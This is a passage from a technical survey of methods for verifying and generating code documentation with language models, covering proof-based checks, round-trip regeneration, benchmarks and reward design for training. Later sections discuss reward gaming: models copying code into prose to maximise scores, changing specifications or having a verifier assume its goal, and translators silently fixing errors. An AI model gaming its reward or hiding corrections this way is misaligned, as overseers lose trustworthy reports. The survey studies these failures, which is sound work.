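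To strengthen weak rules, SpecSyn makes small edits that change the program's behaviour. It then calculates the share of altered programs for which at least one rule no longer verifies, much like the completeness measure for postconditions. If the result is below 75%, the model receives an altered program that still satisfies every rule and writes a new rule to exclude it. For `chunk`, one altered version could drop the last list when it is short. "No inner list is empty" would still be true, but "joining the lists gives back items" would fail. Without this step, SpecSyn's coverage fell from 75.9% to 63.3%. The measure is slightly too high because it also counts an altered program as excluded when a rule is still true but the verifier can't prove it.

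### Writing documentation from proved rules

Ernst and colleagues suggested using Daikon's rules as documentation and wrote that automatically extracted information is "guaranteed to be up to date". That is true only if somebody reruns the miner after every change. Even then, a docstring written from the three runs of `chunk` would still contain the false claim about length.

Starting from proved rules avoids such mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Jiang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show that a true rule may still tell the reader nothing about the function, and that a sentence written from a good rule may not express it properly. They built DocAuth to deal with both problems. It works on functions in ACL2, a programming language with its own theorem prover.

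One example is `implode`, which turns a list of characters into a string. A model wrote that the result is no longer than the input, as measured by ACL2's function `len`, and the prover confirmed it. But `len` returns 0 for every string, so the claim would be true of any function that returns a string.

Jiang and colleagues call a true statement attributable if it would be false for at least one other function that accepts the same inputs and returns the same type of result. For `chunk`, "Joining the lists gives back `items`" is attributable because it would be false for a function that always returns an empty list. "`chunk` returns a list" is not attributable because it only repeats the return type.

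DocAuth produces a sentence as follows:

1. A model reads the function's code and proposes up to 15 formal rules.
2. DocAuth replaces the function with a placeholder about which the prover knows only the interface. If the prover can still prove a rule, the rule is true of every function with that interface, and DocAuth discards it.
3. The prover must then prove each remaining rule for the real function. DocAuth also tries up to 16 simple substitutes, such as a function that always returns the same value or one that returns its own input. The prover first confirms that a substitute fits the interface. If the substitute breaks the rule on some input, the rule is attributable.
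4. A model writes a sentence for each attributable rule, up to four per function.
5. A separate model call translates the sentence back into a formal rule without seeing the original one. DocAuth repeats the checks on the new rule and publishes the sentence only if it passes. The rule and the evidence for it appear with the sentence.

For a function that encodes text in Base64, one rule became the sentence "Encoding an empty character list yields an empty character list". It passed the last step because a substitute function that always returns one character violates it. That step would have rejected the sentence if the model had written only that the result is a character list.

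In a test of DocAuth on 150 functions, three models proposed rules that were true but not attributable for about a third of the functions. Among the rules for which the checks finished, the share of false ones fell from 39.7% with the small model Qwen2.5-7B to 2.0% with the stronger GPT-5.6-terra, while the share that was true but not attributable fell only from 8.5% to 5.3%.

They then compared six ways of using the same three models to write documentation. The table shows four of these methods. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in writing the sentences, translated each sentence back into a rule, and the prover checked whether the rule was attributable.

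| Method | Sentences published | Confirmed as attributable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes from the code, with no checks | 1,724 | 857 | 49.7% |
| Publish only what the prover can prove | 1,301 | 1,078 | 82.9% |
| Also require that a small edit to the code breaks the rule | 927 | 853 | 92.0% |
| DocAuth | 1,238 | 1,172 | 94.7% |

DocAuth's rate was 11.8 percentage points higher than the rate with truth checks alone and 45.0 points higher than the rate with no checks. A sentence also counted as unconfirmed if its translation or proof failed, so the 49.7% doesn't mean that half of the unchecked sentences were false or empty.

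Most of the improvement over checking truth came from the last step, since adding only that step to the truth check raised its rate to 93.9%. Choosing attributable rules at the beginning mainly increased the number of good sentences. The two methods left out of the table used a model to judge whether each sentence described something specific to the function. This raised the rate for unchecked sentences by 4.2 points, far less than the formal checks did. For sentences that had passed the truth check, the rise was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

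The researchers tested whether attribution is useful in practice by making small edits that changed the functions' results but not their interfaces. Of the attributable rules, 64.8% failed after at least one edit, so documentation based on them could reveal that a function had changed. None of the 48 non-attributable rules failed, which follows from their definition.

The 94.7% is limited as a measure of faithfulness because the models that translated the sentences could see the function's code, so they could fill in details that a sentence left out. When Claude Sonnet 5 saw only the interface, the rate fell to 75.7%, still 9.3 points higher than for checking truth alone. In another experiment, a model changed one result, condition or constant in sentences that had passed, and 30% of the altered sentences passed again. Some of these may have been true by luck, but in others the translating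 model probably corrected the mistake without reporting it, as models also seem to do when they translate false sentences into conditions.

Attribution is also a low standard. Even the weak rule "no list has more than `size` elements" is attributable, because a function that puts all the items into one list would break it. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the sentences were important or complete, or whether developers found them useful. DocAuth published nothing for 18.7% of the documents.

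The median cost was only about 5 cents per function and the median time about 220 seconds, with 14 seconds spent in the prover. But the functions had no stored data, were written in a language designed for proofs, and already had at least three proved theorems each. Most Python and Java projects have nothing comparable. Their developers could still use the idea of substitutes by running each documented claim's test on a few wrong functions with the same signature, just as altered versions of a function can expose property-based tests that never fail.

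## Regenerating the program to find what the documentation omits

Checking claims one at a time covers only what the docstring mentions. The `chunk` docstring doesn't mention the TypeError for an open file, so it has no sentence about the error to translate, test or prove. Asking a model to list what is missing produces too many reports to be useful.

A round trip checks for omissions more strictly. A model regenerates the function from its docstring, and a tool compares the new function with the original. If the two behave differently on some input, either the docstring was wrong about that input or didn't specify the behavior, or the model made a coding mistake. CASCADE also regenerates code, but only to filter out bad tests.

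Suppose a model rebuilds `chunk` as a loop that collects one item at a time. This version accepts an open file, while the original raises a TypeError, so a test with a file would expose the omission. But if the model happens to use the same slicing expression as the original, both versions raise the error and the omission stays hidden.

### Round-trip correctness and forward lift

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned this idea into a score for comparing models. A model describes a piece of code x, then writes new code x̂ from each description. The score is

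RTC(x) = average of sim(x̂, x) over all the descriptions and the programs written from them,

where sim measures whether the two programs do the same thing. For code synthesis, sim was 1 if the new code passed all of the project's unit tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers usually sampled three descriptions and one program from each. To score a docstring that already exists, a tester can skip the first step and average over several programs written from it.

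One example comes from more-itertools, a Python library. The code counts recently seen items and lowers the count for the oldest one when a window of items is full. One of three descriptions explained how the count changes but omitted the window condition, and the code written from it failed. Another was false, and its code failed too. The third included the condition and its code passed, so the score was 1/3. The third description was still ambiguous. It called for discarding the oldest element, so the new code removed that element from the window, while the original only reads it. The difference had no effect in that program.

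A model can sometimes write the right code without any description. Forward lift subtracts this part of the score:

lift(x) = RTC(x) − average of sim(x̂, x) when the description is only "TODO: Implement."

On HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, Gemini Nano 2 had a round-trip score of 18.9% and a lift of 3.7 percentage points. Gemini Pro scored 34.8% with a lift of 19.6 points. Both models therefore solved about 15% of the problems with no description, which accounts for most of Nano's score. The average lifts were higher on 5,961 pieces of code from 58 real projects, at 7.0 points for Nano and 21.5 for Pro. Allamanis and colleagues suggest that HumanEval's function names, such as `is_palindrome`, reveal much of what the functions do.

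The name `chunk` is also revealing. The following invented figures, for tests that include a size of −1, show how the two measures can differ.

| Docstring for `chunk` | Rebuilt functions that pass | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 points |
| The current one | 40% | −50 points |
| An accurate one | 100% | 10 points |

An empty docstring gets 90% because most models will write the usual slicing expression from the name alone. The current docstring scores lower because it leads many models to add a check that raises ValueError for −1. A negative lift is a useful warning that a docstring is misleading. A small positive lift is harder to interpret, since the docstring may be poor or the function may have been easy to guess. If the tests used only positive sizes, all three docstrings would score about the same.

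Renaming the function and its parameters before the rebuild would make guessing harder. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation*, gave models descriptions of library functions and had them write programs that called those functions. On a task of tagging objects in pictures, replacing the function names with random strings lowered GPT-3.5's score from 42.2 to 24.0, but GPT-4's only from 63.8 to 58.9. Calling a function is a different task from rebuilding it, and a strong model may recognise a renamed `chunk` from its docstring. The score without a docstring after renaming is still worth measuring, because it shows how much the model can guess.

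### Checking code, docstring and contract against one another

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a third item to the round trip. Each program, written in the language Dafny, has a docstring, code, and formal annotations that serve as its contract. Clover makes six checks, two for each pair of items. In one, Dafny's verifier proves that the code satisfies the contract. In each of the other five, GPT-4 regenerates one item from another, and Clover compares the result with the original.

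Clover compares each kind of item differently. It runs two versions of the code on five inputs, uses the verifier to prove that two contracts are equivalent, and asks GPT-4 whether two docstrings describe the same behaviour. A program must pass all six checks. A contract that allows any result therefore fails, because GPT-4 couldn't rebuild the code from it.

The researchers wrote 60 textbook programs and four wrong versions of each. Clover accepted 45 of the correct programs (75%) when each check had one attempt, and 52 (87%) when a check could pass on any of ten attempts. In both cases, it rejected all 240 wrong versions. Many of the correct programs it rejected failed because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. The researchers then tried Clover on 33 suitable programs from another collection. It rejected nine, and six of those were wrong, including five whose docstrings contradicted their preconditions.

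The results of the separate checks are more informative about documentation. In one group of wrong versions, the researchers changed only the docstring, to make it state more or less than it should. The table shows the four checks that involve the docstring, with ten attempts each.

| Check | Correct programs passed, out of 60 | Wrong docstrings caught, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the code from the docstring | 56 | 37 |
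| Write a docstring from the code | 60 | 54 |
| Write a contract from the docstring | 53 | 54 |
| Write a docstring from the contract | 60 | 34 |

Rebuilding the code from the docstring, the check closest to an ordinary round trip, missed 23 of the 60 wrong docstrings. In some cases GPT-4 probably supplied the missing information itself, and in others the rebuilt code may have behaved like the original on the five inputs. Writing a contract from the docstring caught 17 more, partly because the verifier compares contracts for every possible input. A round trip is therefore a poor substitute for translating the docstring's claims and checking them.

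Clover also needs docstrings that determine exactly one output for every input. Few real docstrings meet this requirement, and few projects have contracts. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked additions and omissions when comparing docstrings that did not contradict each other, so Clover's perfect rejection rate depended on several different checks.

### Revising a docstring until the code can be rebuilt

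Eghbali and colleagues use the round trip to improve documentation as well as to judge it. They make their standard for complete documentation precise by defining documentation-to-code equivalence. A document d is equivalent to code c, for a model L and surrounding code ctx, if L can generate c from d and ctx. In practice, the generated code only has to behave like c.

Whether a docstring meets the definition depends on the model. The same docstring may fail with a weak model and pass with a stronger one that guesses better. If a model can write `chunk` from its name alone, even an empty docstring meets the definition.

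Their tool, Documentary, works on one Python function at a time:

1. A model receives the source file with the function's body removed and writes a new body from the docstring.
2. The same model compares the new body with the original, describes the differences and decides whether the two are equivalent.
3. If they differ, the model corrects the parts of the docstring responsible and adds any missing information. By default, the docstring can't have more lines than the function.
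4. Documentary repeats these steps up to five times. If the bodies still differ, the model removes statements that match nothing in the code and makes one last attempt.

With `chunk`, the first new body would probably check that `size` is positive. The comparison would show that the original has no such check, and the model would correct the ValueError sentence. The word "exactly" would probably stay in the documentation, because the model would write the usual slicing expression anyway. The documentation would also still omit the TypeError, because the comparison prompt instructs the model to ignore implicit errors.

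Eghbali and colleagues tested Documentary on 238 functions from 12 projects, using GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. The model wrote each function's body once more using its final docstring, and the researchers ran the project's tests. The new code gave the same test results as the original for 127 functions (53.4%), compared with 81 (34.0%) when the model had written the docstrings in a single step. The average cost was less than one cent per function. The researchers did not test empty docstrings, so it is unclear how many of the 127 functions the model could have rebuilt from the rest of the file alone.

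When Documentary declared a docstring equivalent, the tests confirmed this only 66.4% of the time. The model may have overlooked a difference between the two bodies, or it may have written a correct body during the loop and a wrong one for the final test. A later part of the paper gives this precision as 88.9% and doesn't explain the discrepancy. At the lower figure, about one in three declarations is wrong, so a project with tests should run them inside the loop. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026), which studied round trips that must recover the exact starting point, also found that self-correction stopped helping after the first revision.

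The new docstrings helped a model predict what functions return. The researchers took 480 assertions from existing tests, hid the expected values, and asked a model to fill them in from each function's signature and docstring. It got 58.3% right with the original docstrings, 70.2% with docstrings generated in one step, and 74.2% with Documentary's. The abstract reports gains of 12.8% to 24.5%, but these results give gains of 4.0 percentage points over the one-step docstrings and 15.9 over the originals, or 6% and 27% in relative terms. Most of the improvement over the originals came from using generated docstrings, even those written in one step. The round trip added 19 correct answers, and chance could explain much of that difference.

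Eleven people then used the docstrings to understand and edit six functions. Each person had the original docstrings for three functions and Documentary's fuller ones for the other three, and could read the code throughout. They rated how much the docstrings helped on a scale from 1 to 5. For understanding the code, the average rating was 3.76 with Documentary and 2.58 with the originals (p = 0.0004). For editing, the averages were 2.85 and 2.15 (p = 0.04). The editing result is weak, because the researchers compared seven measures and their statistical test treated repeated ratings by one person as independent. The tasks took an average of 6.48 minutes with either kind of docstring.

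### A benchmark for documentation that coding agents read

Coding agents often work on projects too large to read in full, so they could benefit from descriptions that can stand in for the code. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) presents a benchmark for finding such descriptions. One model describes a source file, and another rebuilds the file from the description, a list of the names it must define, and the rest of the project. The description's fidelity is the share of the file's original tests that the rebuilt file passes. Its density is its length in tokens divided by that of the code.

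The benchmark contains 11 files from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With a plain prompt, the average fidelity was 0.32, and four files scored zero in every run. Files with denser descriptions had higher fidelity (a correlation of 0.88), but the largest files also tended to have the least dense descriptions, so size may explain part of the correlation. The only file rebuilt perfectly had just 48 lines, and its description was 57% longer than its code.

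A score of zero can make a description look worse than it is, because other parts of SymPy import these files, and a single missing name can stop every test from running. Other descriptions failed because they left out an exact message that the tests checked, or a rule, such as that an object must never change.

Arman and Molybog then used the score to improve the prompt for writing descriptions. In each round, a model rewrote the prompt, and the program kept the new version if it increased

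average fidelity − 0.1 × (average number of words / 300).

An extra 300 words therefore had to raise fidelity by more than 0.1 to be worthwhile. On three training files, fidelity rose to 1.0 and the descriptions then became shorter. On two other files, fidelity rose from 0.5 to 1.0. The final prompt requires every import, the exact values of constants, and the conditions for each exception and returned value. It excludes conceptual overviews and explanations of design choices.

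The improved descriptions were very useful when an agent could not see the file. The researchers gave an agent a bug report and had it write a corrected version of the whole file. This version passed 8% of the tests when the agent had only the bug report, 21% when it also had a description from the plain prompt, and 71% when that description came from the improved prompt.

The advantage disappeared when the agent could read the file. The table shows how many bugs or other issues agents resolved. The short descriptions were about 80 words long. SWE-ContextBench is a separate benchmark of real issues from open-source projects.

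| Tasks and model | Number of tasks | Report only | With short description | With full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own tasks, Qwen 3.6 | 43 | 14 | | 11 |
| Researchers' Django tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| SWE-ContextBench Django tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 15 | 16 | |
| SWE-ContextBench Lite, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58 | 33 | 29 | |

A description scores higher on the benchmark when it restates the file, but a restatement adds nothing for an agent that has the original. Full descriptions sometimes even led agents to rewrite a file that needed only a small correction. Resolving an issue may also require knowing what the code was meant to do, which the improved prompt leaves out.

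The evidence that descriptions never help is weaker than Arman and Molybog suggest. They gave the agent notes from related past tasks to show that their evaluation could detect a benefit. The agent resolved 15 of 29 tasks with the notes and 14 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. In the larger test, it did slightly worse with the notes than with the report alone. The evaluation could have missed a small benefit, but a gain as large as the one from 21% to 71% would have been obvious.

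### Whether a text that can rebuild the code is true and useful

A successful rebuild shows that a model could reproduce the behaviour covered by the comparison. It doesn't follow that the text is good documentation. The simplest way to get a perfect score is to copy the code into English:

"Returns a list containing items[i:i+size] for every i from 0 up to the length of items, in steps of size."

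Almost any model could rebuild `chunk` from this sentence. It is true, but readers still have to work out that the last list may be short and that a negative size gives an empty result. Allamanis and colleagues limited descriptions to 128 characters so that longer ones would have no advantage. They also warn that a model trained to maximise the round-trip score may learn to repeat the code. Documentary allows a description as many lines as the function has, which leaves room for a line-by-line copy.

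A text can also contain a false sentence that does not affect the rebuild. Eghbali and colleagues print a docstring that passed Documentary's equivalence check, for a function in the coding agent OpenHands that reads a list of websites allowed to send requests to the program. According to the docstring, the list is empty if nobody has set it, "allowing all origins". This appears to be false, since an empty list normally allows no outside websites, and a developer who believed it could misjudge the program's security. But because the phrase describes a consequence of the code rather than a step in it, a model that reads the docstring will still create an empty list, and the new function will match the original.

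Regeneration doesn't catch the incorrect word "exactly" in the `chunk` docstring for a different reason. The sentence containing it contradicts the one about joining, so the rebuilding model can't follow both and will probably write the familiar slicing expression. A prompt could require the model to follow every sentence literally and report any contradictions before writing code. Even then, each claim needs its own test, because a model can correct a mistake without reporting it.

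Finally, a person may want much less detail than a model needs to rebuild the code. To evaluate MemDocAgent, Bae and colleagues had models rebuild 564 Python functions from different kinds of documentation. Generated documents could score higher than the original developers' docstrings. The researchers attribute this to the developers' habit of writing short summaries, but a low score doesn't mean those summaries were bad for their readers.

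Arman and Molybog found something similar with OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents. Its clear description of one file's public functions scored zero for fidelity because it left out a private helper function that the tests imported. Someone who only calls the public functions doesn't need to know about the helper.

An experiment with an access-control program shows that even faithful documentation may lack what a reader needs. The program applied its rules in the order it received them, and OpenWiki described this correctly. The intended policy was to apply rules by priority, with a refusal overriding a permission of equal priority. An agent had to add a method that followed the intended policy. It failed all four attempts with OpenWiki's text and succeeded in all four with a description of the policy. That description would be false as an account of the existing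 code, so a round trip should reject it.

Tests of behaviour also can't measure everything that documentation conveys. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries from a statement of their purpose and some of the tests, sometimes with requirements and an architecture description that a model had recovered from the original code. With the extra documents, the agent passed 35.8% of the hidden tests instead of 33.7%. That difference could be chance, though the agent used all of its 1,000 steps in 69% of runs, which may have hidden an effect. The extra documents did make its division of the code into modules significantly closer to the original, with an F1 score of 0.63 instead of 0.54.

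For most documentation, the differences that a round trip reveals are more useful than the score. A tester can have a model rebuild the function from its docstring several times and look for inputs on which the new versions behave differently. If some versions of `chunk` accept an open file and others raise an error, the docstring doesn't make clear whether `chunk` should accept one. The tester can then run the original on a file to see what it does, and decide whether users need to know.

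## Using the checks to train models to write truthfully

The checks described so far find false sentences in documentation that is already written. Their results could also help train a model to write fewer false sentences. A developer can use them to remove bad examples from the training data, choose the best of several drafts, or provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

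The checker's mistakes do the least damage when it filters existing training data, more when it chooses among a model's drafts, and the most when its scores are the reward in reinforcement learning. People wrote the existing data without regard to the checker, so false docstrings pass only by accident. Choosing the highest-scoring draft favours drafts that the checker overrates, and reinforcement learning gradually teaches the model to produce such drafts.

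### Filtering the training data

Public code contains many poor docstrings, and models imitate them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex-D, an early model trained to write docstrings. One of its outputs was "I just found this function online".

A filter for training data doesn't need high precision. The hypothetical checker in the first section flagged 80 of 100 wrong documents and 90 of 900 good ones, which is too many false alarms for a developer. But deleting all 170 flagged documents from a training set leaves 830, of which 20 are wrong, so the share of wrong documents falls from 10% to 2.4%. Losing 90 good examples matters little if there are millions more, unless the lost examples are all of one kind. For example, a filter that has to run the code might delete most functions that use a database, leaving the model few docstrings for such functions.

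Existing filters mostly look for more obvious faults than false sentences. *The Vault* (2023), a large collection of functions paired with descriptions, used a classifier to remove descriptions unrelated to the code. On average, the classifier scored a matching pair higher than a mismatched one about 89% of the time.

Vitale, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Datasets for Code Summarization*, tested whether filtering the training data improves a model's summaries. They used SIDE, which scores how well a summary fits a Java method from −1 to 1. One of their two training sets had 1,184,438 examples, of which 540,170 scored at least 0.9. They trained a small model, CodeT5+, on the full set, on the high-scoring examples, and on a random selection of the same size. All three versions wrote summaries of similar quality. Filtering saved up to 111 hours of training, but removing examples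 at random would have saved about as much.

False training examples may still be harmful. Vitale and colleagues judged quality by how closely the new summaries resembled human-written ones, using BLEU and two similar measures. A model could stop making false claims with little effect on these scores, and SIDE might not reflect the change either. A better experiment would filter the training examples with a check that runs the code, then count the false claims in the trained model's docstrings.

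### Choosing the best of several drafts

A model can also write several docstrings for the same function and keep the one that does best on the checks. Patel and colleagues prepared descriptions for their experiments in a similar way. They had GPT-4 rebuild each function from its description alone, then tested the rebuilt function inside a program that used the original. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* describes the reverse, ranking several programs by how likely Codex-D was to produce the original docstring from each.

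Choosing from more drafts makes the checker more likely to pick a bad one. Suppose that one draft in 50 just restates the code line by line in English, and that the checker always gives such drafts the highest score. Someone who takes a single draft gets a restatement 2% of the time. Taking the highest-scoring of 4 drafts raises this to 8%, and taking the highest-scoring of 64 raises it to 73%.

Evidence from outside software suggests that selecting training answers for accuracy can also make a model's answers less informative. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer factual questions at length. Their checker, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and compares each with web search results. The model wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the one with the largest share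 of supported claims. Across six sets of test questions, the average share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

They then trained the model on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the more accurate one. The two answers in each pair had to be similar in length, so that the model would not simply learn to write less. The share of supported claims rose to 67.8%, and the number per answer recovered to 25.7. Even with lengths matched, however, GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

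### Using a score as the reward

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several drafts for the same function and a program scores each one. Training makes drafts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every draft gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

Few published experiments reward documentation for being accurate. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software, published between 2018 and 2025. The three systems it covers for writing descriptions of code all rewarded similarity to a human-written text, usually measured with BLEU. Masud and colleagues recommend similarity as the main reward for this task, though they acknowledge that it captures shared wording better than meaning. A model trained this way learns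 to write like a developer, but its descriptions can still be false.

*ExecVerify* (2026) trains a related skill by rewarding a model for correctly predicting what a program does at each step. These predictions are about a single run, so a computer can record the right answers, but most sentences in a docstring are about all permitted inputs.

One obstacle to using stronger checks is that they can be slow. In their reinforcement learning experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to score about 16,000 answers. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, or 22 days to score them all one at a time. The researchers rewrote it to take less than five seconds per answer. Name lookups and doctests are fast enough for this kind of training, but DocAuth typically took several minutes per function.

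### BatCoder

The closest published experiment uses a round trip as the reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *BatCoder*, trained a model to describe code and to write code from descriptions at the same time. They used only code, without any human-written documentation. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model receives a function and writes eight descriptions of it. Each should contain an explanation in words, at least one example and the line that defines the function.
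2. A program checks the format. A description scores 1 if it fits exactly, 0.5 if there is extra text after the required parts, and 0 if it is unusable. The program cuts off any extra text.
3. The same model writes the function again from each usable description.
4. A tool called CSSG compares the new code with the original and gives a similarity from 0 to 1. It compares graphs of how the statements in each program depend on one another.
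5. The new code earns the similarity as its reward. The description earns the similarity multiplied by its format score.

A description in the right format therefore earns 0.8 if the code rebuilt from it has a similarity of 0.8. The same description with extra text at the end would earn 0.4.

The researchers started from two sizes of Qwen2.5, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of programming problems each model solved on its first attempt.

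| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 81.7% | 83.5% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| MBPP (Python) | 78.6% | 81.0% | 73.0% | 75.9% |
| MultiPL-E, Ruby | 3.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| MultiPL-E, Go | 34.4% | 39.0% | 33.8% | 37.7% |

After training, the larger model solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems. The gains are small in Python but appear at both model sizes and in every language.

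All of these benchmarks measure how well the model writes code, not how well it describes it. The best indirect evidence about the descriptions comes from a further test in Ruby. The smaller model solved 10.6% of the problems when trained both to write descriptions and to rebuild code, but only 1.9% without the training on writing descriptions. When it was trained to produce code from the original model's descriptions, it solved 6.2%. Apparently, the descriptions became more useful to the model as it trained. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the expected layout, because a model that solves 73.8% of the Python problems and none of the Ruby ones is probably making a basic formatting mistake in Ruby.

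The only direct evidence about the documentation is one example, a Ruby function that logs a test user in to a website. According to Xu, Lu and colleagues, the original model's description gave little beyond the fact that the function performs a login. The trained model's description covers visiting the login page, filling in the email address and password, and clicking the button. It is more detailed, but the researchers do not identify a false statement that training removed. The new description also follows the code step by step, as one would expect when the reward is for rebuilding the code. Its example has a description of the same steps where the output should be, so nobody could run it as a doctest. The example still passed the format check because BatCoder never runs the examples.

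BatCoder therefore does not measure whether its documentation became more accurate. To find out, someone would have to count the false claims in descriptions the model wrote of the same functions before and after training.

The reward shares the weaknesses of other round trips. It would probably discourage the ValueError sentence in `chunk` but not the word "exactly". Unlike forward lift, it doesn't subtract what the model could have guessed from the function's name. Because CSSG compares the structure of the code, a loop that behaves the same as `chunk` would probably score lower than the original expression. This favours descriptions that specify how to write the code.

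Because the same model writes and reads the descriptions, it could also develop shorthand that only it understands. The model became slightly better at following the human-written descriptions in HumanEval, which suggests that it developed little of it. Giving BatCoder's descriptions to a different model would test this more directly.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), which compared several rewards on four models, gives another reason for caution about rewards based on similarity and format. A reward based on running the code raised Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score from 88.4% to 91.5%. A reward for similarity lowered that score, and one for format slightly lowered two other scores. Another model, DiffuCoder, fell from 65.2% to 49.4% with a reward for valid syntax. These experiments don't contradict BatCoder's gains, because they trained models to write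 code and did not include a round trip. But they suggest that checking the code's behaviour gives a better training signal than checking its appearance.

### A reward from a program verifier

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter check. The model receives a formal specification in a language such as Dafny. It must write a program, along with the loop invariants and other annotations that a verifier needs to prove that the program meets the specification. The model can run the verifier, read its error messages and try again, for up to 20 turns.

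A verifier normally gives only a pass or a fail. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. Ma, Zhang and colleagues instead count how many of the necessary facts, called proof obligations, the verifier could establish. They sort the obligations into categories such as postconditions and loop invariants, calculate the share proved in each, and take a weighted average:

obligation ratio = sum of (weight × share proved) / sum of weights.

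When the model writes the program itself, postconditions get a weight of 1 and safety conditions, such as staying within the bounds of an array, get 0.5. If a program has only these two kinds of obligation and meets one of its two postconditions and all its safety conditions, its ratio is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 0.67.

The researchers count the obligations before the model starts, so it can't improve its score by adding easy ones, such as the loop invariant `true`. A separate audit checks for cheating, and its result outweighs the verifier's.

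| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Proves everything, with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Proves part of it honestly | 0 to 1 |
| Changes the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Tells the verifier to assume what it should prove | −2 or lower |

A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model verified 66.1% of held-out DafnyBench programs before training with this reward and 93.5% after. Under the same conditions, the model reached 71.0% when the reward was 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else, so most of the gain came from giving credit for partial proofs. Training the model to imitate correct solutions lowered its score to 53.2%. Training only on correct examples therefore does not always improve a model, though these examples showed only finished proofs and the test required the model to repair its own attempts.

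Part of the 93.5% comes from a second model that specialises in proofs and fills in missing annotations. Without it, the result was 88.7%. The figures are also slightly too high because the researchers reported results for the version of each model that did best on the held-out programs.

The audit could check whether the model had changed the specification because a person had already written it. When a model writes documentation, it writes the specification too. If it earned a reward whenever the code satisfied its docstring, it could write a docstring that any code would satisfy. A similar reward for documentation would need something the model can't change, such as a list of questions that the docstring must answer.

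### Three docstrings and three rewards

The choice of reward determines what kind of docstring a model learns to write. Suppose that one model documents `chunk` with six claims, one per line:

```python
"""Splits items into a list of lists.
The lists keep the original order.
Each list has size elements, except that the last may have fewer.
No list is empty.
If items is empty, so is the result.
Raises ValueError if size is not positive.
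"""
```

The first five claims are true for positive sizes, and the last is false for negative sizes. A second model writes only "Returns a list." A third uses the English copy of the code from the previous section, counted as one claim in the table. The last column gives invented rates for tests that include a size of −1.

| Docstring | True claims | False claims | Share true | True minus twice false | Rebuilt functions that pass |
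|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six claims | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 3 | 40% |
| "Returns a list." | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 90% |
| The code in English | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 100% |

Rewarding the share of claims that are true teaches the model to say almost nothing. If the reward is instead the number of true claims minus twice the number of false ones, the fullest docstring scores highest, despite its error. With the round-trip check, the docstring that copies the code scores highest, and "Returns a list." scores almost as well because the code is easy to guess.

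The penalty for a false claim also determines how sure the model should be before it writes something. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses k points, a claim with probability p of being true has an expected reward of

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With k = 2, the model gains by including any claim that is more than 67% likely to be true. That is far too low for documentation. To make it leave out claims that are less than 95% certain, k would have to be 19.

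But a heavy penalty requires a checker that rarely rejects true claims. If it rejects a fraction f of them, a true claim scores (1 − f) − kf on average, which is negative when f is greater than 1/(k + 1). With k = 19, training with a checker that rejects more than 5% of true claims would teach the model to write nothing. And if the checker always accepts a certain type of claim, every false claim of that type scores a full point, whatever k is.

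Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a slightly different share, dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. Adding one prevents division by zero but also favours longer answers. The docstring with six claims would score 5/7, or 0.71, and "Returns a list." only 0.50. This may explain why the number of supported claims per answer rose in their experiment even when accuracy was the only reward. The table shows the results of adding other terms to the reward.

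| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o preferred the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding detail increased both the number and the share of true claims but made the answers worse, because the model added general facts that did not answer the question. In an early experiment, an answer about the lawyer Leon Wildes described him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term, which gives a bonus when a language model rates the new answer above the original model's, largely solved this but slightly reduced accuracy.

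### Closing the shortcuts

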